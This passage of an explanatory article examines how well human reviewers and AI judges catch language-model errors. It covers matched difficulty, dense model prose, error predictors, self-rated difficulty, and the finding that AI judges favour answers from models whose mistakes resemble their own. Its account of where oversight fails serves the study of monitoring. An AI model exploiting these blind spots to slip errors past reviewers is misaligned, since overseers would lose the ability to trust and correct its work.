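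These results depend on the catch rates. If reviewers noticed 70 per cent of errors on both kinds of question, a full review would catch 35 errors with or without a match. Checking only the hard half would catch 31.5 errors with a match and 17.5 without one, so a match would never be a disadvantage. But if reviewers noticed only 10 per cent of errors on hard questions, checking the hard half would catch 4.5 matched errors, the same as checking the easy half, so knowing where most of the errors were wouldn't help.

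When models and people find the same things hard, reviewers catch an average of 4.5 errors per hundred hard answers they check and 0.9 per hundred easy ones. Checking the hard answers is therefore a better use of time unless each takes more than five times as long to check as an easy one.

The 90 per cent figure assumes that reviewers read the easy answers carefully. If they skim those answers because they expect no mistakes, and notice only half the errors, a full review catches 25 errors in both cases and the advantage of unmatched errors disappears. In practice, people can miss many errors in easy material. In the 2024 study of 32 models, people accepted wrong answers rarely enough to be safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

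### Sentences that the model and the reviewer both misread

Garden path sentences show how reviewers can miss a model's errors when both find the same material hard. Suppose a source contains the sentence "The chef hired last month worked overtime", and a model's summary wrongly reports that the chef hired someone. On questions about sentences of this type, GPT-5 at low effort was wrong 35 per cent of the time and people were wrong 58 per cent of the time. At that rate, the model would misread 35 of every 100 such sentences. If reviewers misread the source as often as those people did, and independently of the model, they would accept about 20 of the 35 errors. They would accept more if they and the model tended to misread the same sentences.

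Reviewers should do better than this in practice, because they can reread the source and the people in that experiment could not. But a reviewer who has just read that the chef hired someone may expect to find that meaning in the source. None of the comprehension experiments tested this, but reading the source before the summary would be an easy precaution.

A second reviewer helps only if the two miss different errors. Two people who each notice half the errors on hard questions will together notice 75 per cent if their misses are independent, but still only half if they miss the same ones.

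Some sentences are hard only for the model, such as "Ann ordered soup and Ben salad". If a summary said that Ann ordered both, a reviewer who checked would notice at once, but reviewers might not check a sentence that seems easy to them. Careful reading can help them catch misreadings that people and models share, but to catch errors like this one, they also need to check some of the easy sentences.

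A shared misreading is sometimes harmless. If the model and the reviewer both take "No error is too small to be disregarded" in its usual sense, they understand what the writer meant. But in a contract the literal wording might matter, and nobody involved would have noticed it.

### Model answers that are hard to read

A reviewer's chance of noticing an error also depends on how clearly the model writes. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models and counted features that psychologists have linked to reading difficulty. Nine of the models were recent, including several versions of Claude and GPT-5.6, and five were small open models. The table gives examples from the models' writing.

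| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "a first name he'd never hear anyone use" |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| Related words far apart | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat" |
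| Word pairs missing from a large collection of human writing | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" |

Clark and colleagues compared language models' writing with film subtitles, posts from a question-and-answer site and student essays. All nine recent models used inanimate subjects and rare word sequences more often than people did. Most also put related words further apart, strung more nouns together, and left out "that" more often in conversation.

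People and models wrote about different things, so Clark and colleagues also translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but keeps roughly the same content. This made most of the features less common. That alone is weak evidence, because machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording no matter who wrote it. The small Llama models' text changed little, which is stronger evidence. Within the Olmo family, the change in rare word sequences was smallest for the model with only basic training, larger for the one trained to follow instructions, and largest for the one trained to reason.

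Clark and colleagues suspect that developers cause this when they reward models for correct answers and limit how much they can write. To see whether this could happen, they trained a small model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, and penalised it for length. When nothing in the training kept it close to the original model, it left out the optional "that" over 98 per cent of the time, even with the smallest penalty. The omission spread to phrases such as "sure that", which had not been in the training, but the preference for shorter wording spread to only one of four unrelated choices between a longer and a shorter wording. The experiment shows that a length penalty can produce this kind of writing, but not that it did so in the large models.

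The problem doesn't have to get worse as models improve. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, although only eight of the differences were clear.

Clark and colleagues did not time readers or test whether they missed errors, so it is uncertain how dense writing affects reviewers. In the invented example, if dense writing lowered the catch rates from 90 to 70 per cent on easy questions and from 50 to 40 per cent on hard ones, the number of errors caught in a full review would fall from 27 to 21.5 for matched errors and from 35 to 27.5 for unmatched ones.

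Dense writing can also make an answer hard to check even when the question was easy. For example, a model might write that its tests were "verified red against the original". Programmers call a failing test "red", so this presumably means that the tests failed on the old code, as they should if they detect the bug. An overseer might wrongly take it to mean that the new code failed. Models can connect distant words more easily than people can, so a sentence that is easy for a model to process may be hard for a human reviewer.

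### Predictors trained on a model's record

An overseer can also ignore how hard people find a task and learn from a model's past results. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this, developed by the group around José Hernández-Orallo that ran the 2024 study of 32 models.

The researchers first had GPT-4o follow written instructions to score 16,108 questions from 20 published tests. It scored each question on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more, which measure how much the question demands abilities such as logical reasoning and knowledge of subjects such as natural science. Its scores agreed well with those of five people on a sample. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models and, for each model, trained a program to predict from a question's scores whether the model would answer it correctly.

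The same results give each model's ability on a scale, which is the level at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. One 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It solves 90.5 per cent of GSM8K, a school mathematics test whose typical question requires levels of only 2 and 1 on those scales. It solves 13.3 per cent of a set of olympiad problems that require levels of around 4 and sometimes 5.

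The usual measure of such a predictor is AUROC, the chance that the predictor rates a question the model got wrong as riskier than one it got right. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. In the invented example, sorting the questions into easy and hard would score 0.71 with a match and 0.5 without one. Averaged over the 15 models, the trained predictors scored 0.84 on kinds of question they had seen in training, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new tests.

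That makes them useful on unfamiliar material, but much less reliable there than on familiar material. According to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, the drop on new tests was mainly in reasoning models, whose scores fell by 0.05 to 0.11. The preprint suggests that the training questions covered too few combinations of demands and included too few very hard questions. The most capable model in the study was OpenAI's o1, so the results may not hold for current models.

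Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a short account of the same work, reports that the method predicts results with about 88 per cent accuracy for GPT-4o and a large Llama model. That figure is probably AUROC, not the share of predictions that were right, because the method's AUROC scores for the two models on familiar tasks were 0.88 and 0.87.

With a good predictor of a model's errors, an overseer could know where to look, as with matched errors, and still find many of the errors easy to spot, as with unmatched ones. Suppose that errors in the invented example are unrelated to human difficulty, but that 45 of the 50 fall in the half of the answers that a predictor rates as riskier, split evenly between easy and hard questions. Checking that half would catch 31.5 errors, compared with 22.5 from checking the hard half of a matched model's answers.

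Probes that read a model's activations can do a similar job. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* that probes trained on a model's own successes predicted its errors on competition mathematics better than the problems' difficulty for people did. The probes worked less well when the model they tested reasoned for longer.

### Hard jobs and bad attempts

On long jobs, such as fixing a bug in a large program, the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so knowing that a job is hard doesn't show which attempts failed.

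*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. But it gives every attempt at a task the same score, so within either task it does no better than guessing.

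Many published predictors appear to have this weakness. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts by the same agent at the same task, and programs that monitored the early part of each attempt scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Their simulations suggest that stopping unpromising attempts early would be worthwhile only with scores of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Allocating computing time by task difficulty was more effective.

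*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) reports a similar gap on 500 software problems. Its predictors used what seven models had done so far on each problem and scored about 0.62. A predictor based only on how many of 16 other models had failed the same problem scored 0.92.

An overseer couldn't expect to match that second result, because nobody has 16 other models' results for a new job. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an earlier predictor that scored 0.84 on new problems using only properties of the task. So it seems possible to predict, before an agent starts, which jobs will need checking.

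Chance still limits these predictions. Shi and Assunção also analysed repeated attempts by two older Llama models and found that problem difficulty accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in results, while differences between attempts by the same model on the same problem accounted for 42 per cent. An overseer who knows that an agent usually succeeds at a job therefore still has some reason to check each attempt.

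### Asking the model how hard a question is

Human checking would be simpler if models could identify which of their answers needed it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested this with 60 graduate-level economics problems and 38 models. Each model rated the difficulty of the problems from 1 to 10 without solving them, and tried to solve them in separate sessions. It also tried to solve versions with a red herring, an irrelevant passage that typically added 37 words and didn't change the correct answer.

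| Model's rating of the original problem | Correct on the original | Correct with the red herring |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 67% | 49% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 68% | 53% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59% | 49% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38% | 32% |

The models recognised the hardest problems, but their difficulty ratings were otherwise a poor guide to accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed over the lower half of the ratings, and the overall correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185. An overseer who checked the problems rated hardest would cover 17 per cent of the original answers and find only about 27 per cent of the errors, though this is better than checking at random.

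Red herrings made the ratings even less useful. They hurt performance most on problems the models had rated as easy. This is partly because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse with a red herring added, and such cases made up 42 per cent of the hardest group but only 14 per cent of the easiest. The pattern weakened when Akimitsu left these cases out. Models also rated the versions with red herrings as slightly easier than the originals, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

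Akimitsu suggests that human reviewers are least likely to check the problems that are routine for models. That is plausible if reviewers rely on the models' ratings, but the study didn't include any reviewers.

Models' answers to more specific questions about a task may predict their errors better than their stated confidence does. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked 12 models to answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves in seven ways, including their confidence, the effort the task needed and their ability to do it. In most cases, ratings of effort and ability predicted errors at least as well as confidence did. Effort ratings predicted errors best on reasoning tasks, while ability or confidence ratings did so on recall tasks.

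Using the best of the seven ratings for each model raised AUROC by an average of 7 to 10 points over confidence alone, depending on the tasks and type of model. This probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose each model's best rating after seeing the results. An overseer would need a record of a model's past answers to know which rating to trust. Still, the results suggest that how a user asks matters. Akimitsu's models judged the problem before trying it, while these models judged their own attempt.

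Language models can fail to predict what people will find hard. *Atom Learning Model (ALM)* (2026) describes a teaching system in which a language model wrote school questions and labelled each as basic, moderate or advanced. For 730 of these questions, the rank correlation between the labels and how often pupils answered correctly was −0.01.

### AI reviewers that make the same mistakes

An overseer with too many answers to check may have another model check some of them. This works best when the second model makes different mistakes from the first.

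Suppose a second model answers the same 1,000 questions and gets 90 per cent right, and the overseer looks at every question on which the two models disagree. If their errors are independent, the second model will also fail on about 5 of the 50 questions that the first got wrong. Even if it gives the same wrong answer to all 5, the overseer will see the other 45. If it instead repeats the first model's mistake on 30 of the 50, the overseer will see only 20. The second model is 90 per cent accurate in both cases, so its test score would not reveal the difference.

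Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. They adapted error consistency, which counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. Goel and colleagues counted agreement only when the models chose the same option, and used the probability that each model gave to every option:

agreement on a question = Σ (first model's probability × second model's probability)

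If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, their agreement is (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3), or 0.62. The researchers averaged this over all the questions and then corrected for chance.

Researchers had nine models judge other models' written answers to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 per cent from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51 per cent against 41. The bias also appeared between models from different families.

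Goel and colleagues also studied 130 models, grouping them by accuracy and comparing only pairs from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this. If the trend continues, an overseer will get less help from AI reviewers just as models' mistakes become harder for people to find.

The results are correlations from multiple-choice tests, and the models date from early 2025 or before. But there is later evidence that models struggle with the same questions. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) ranks questions by how little probability a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gives to the correct answer. The riskiest 23 per cent of questions contained an estimated 66 per cent of other models' errors. (The ranking requires the correct answers, so it can help researchers build a test but can't flag errors in new work.)

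An overseer can test an AI reviewer on answers known to be wrong, preferably ones from the model it will review. People may also notice errors that both the reviewer and the model miss, especially on questions that people find easy. But if the reviewer, the model and the person all misread the same sentence, adding the AI reviewer only makes a wrong answer look more reliable.

### When checking is cheaper than answering

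One objection is that an overseer only has to verify the answer, not solve the problem. A question can be very hard to answer but easy to check, and then how hard people find it to answer is a poor predictor of whether a reviewer will catch an error.

Reviewers can check some answers without solving the problem themselves. They can compare the letters of an anagram, or multiply the answer to a division back. This is partly true of the Dutch word puzzles. *The Shared Word* examined the puzzles that people missed and GPT-5.6 Sol solved, and found no single reason for the model's success. It suggests that Sol was better at thinking of possible words and choosing between them. A reviewer who sees Sol's answer doesn't have to think of the word, but still has to test it against all three clues, and some of Sol's wrong answers fitted only some of the clues.

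When checks are quick and reliable, an overseer can check everything and catch nearly all the errors, whether or not the model finds the same things hard as people do. Software can do some of this checking, such as by running tests on a program, but a program can pass every test and still fail in a case the tests don't cover.

Checking takes more work when the answer can't be tested separately from the reasoning. In Akimitsu's economics problems, a solver first has to decide what kind of situation the problem describes, such as whether a spending limit actually restricts the buyer. Someone who accepts the wrong choice may find no fault in the calculations that follow. The wrong answers also looked much like right ones. When the models had to explain their work, accuracy fell from 62 per cent on the original problems to 49 per cent with the red herring, but the final answer followed from the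 stated reasoning almost as often, 85 per cent of the time compared with 86.

Asking the model again is a poor way to check its answer. Models were about as consistent over five attempts with the red herring as without it, so they often repeated the same wrong answer. Akimitsu concludes that finding such errors requires a known answer, an independent solver or a changed version of the problem. An overseer could remove an irrelevant passage and see whether the answer changes, but would first have to recognise that it was irrelevant.

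How long a fact takes to check can depend on whether the reviewer has a reliable source. A reviewer can look up the largest city near Toronto in a few minutes, but checking a report with two hundred such claims would take days.

Omissions often take more work to find than other errors. In Spelling Bee, a reviewer can quickly confirm that each word in a model's list is allowed, but has to search the letters again to notice that "data" is missing. A contract summary presents the same problem. The reviewer can compare each sentence with the clause it describes, but to find a clause that the summary leaves out, they have to read the whole contract, which they had hoped to avoid.
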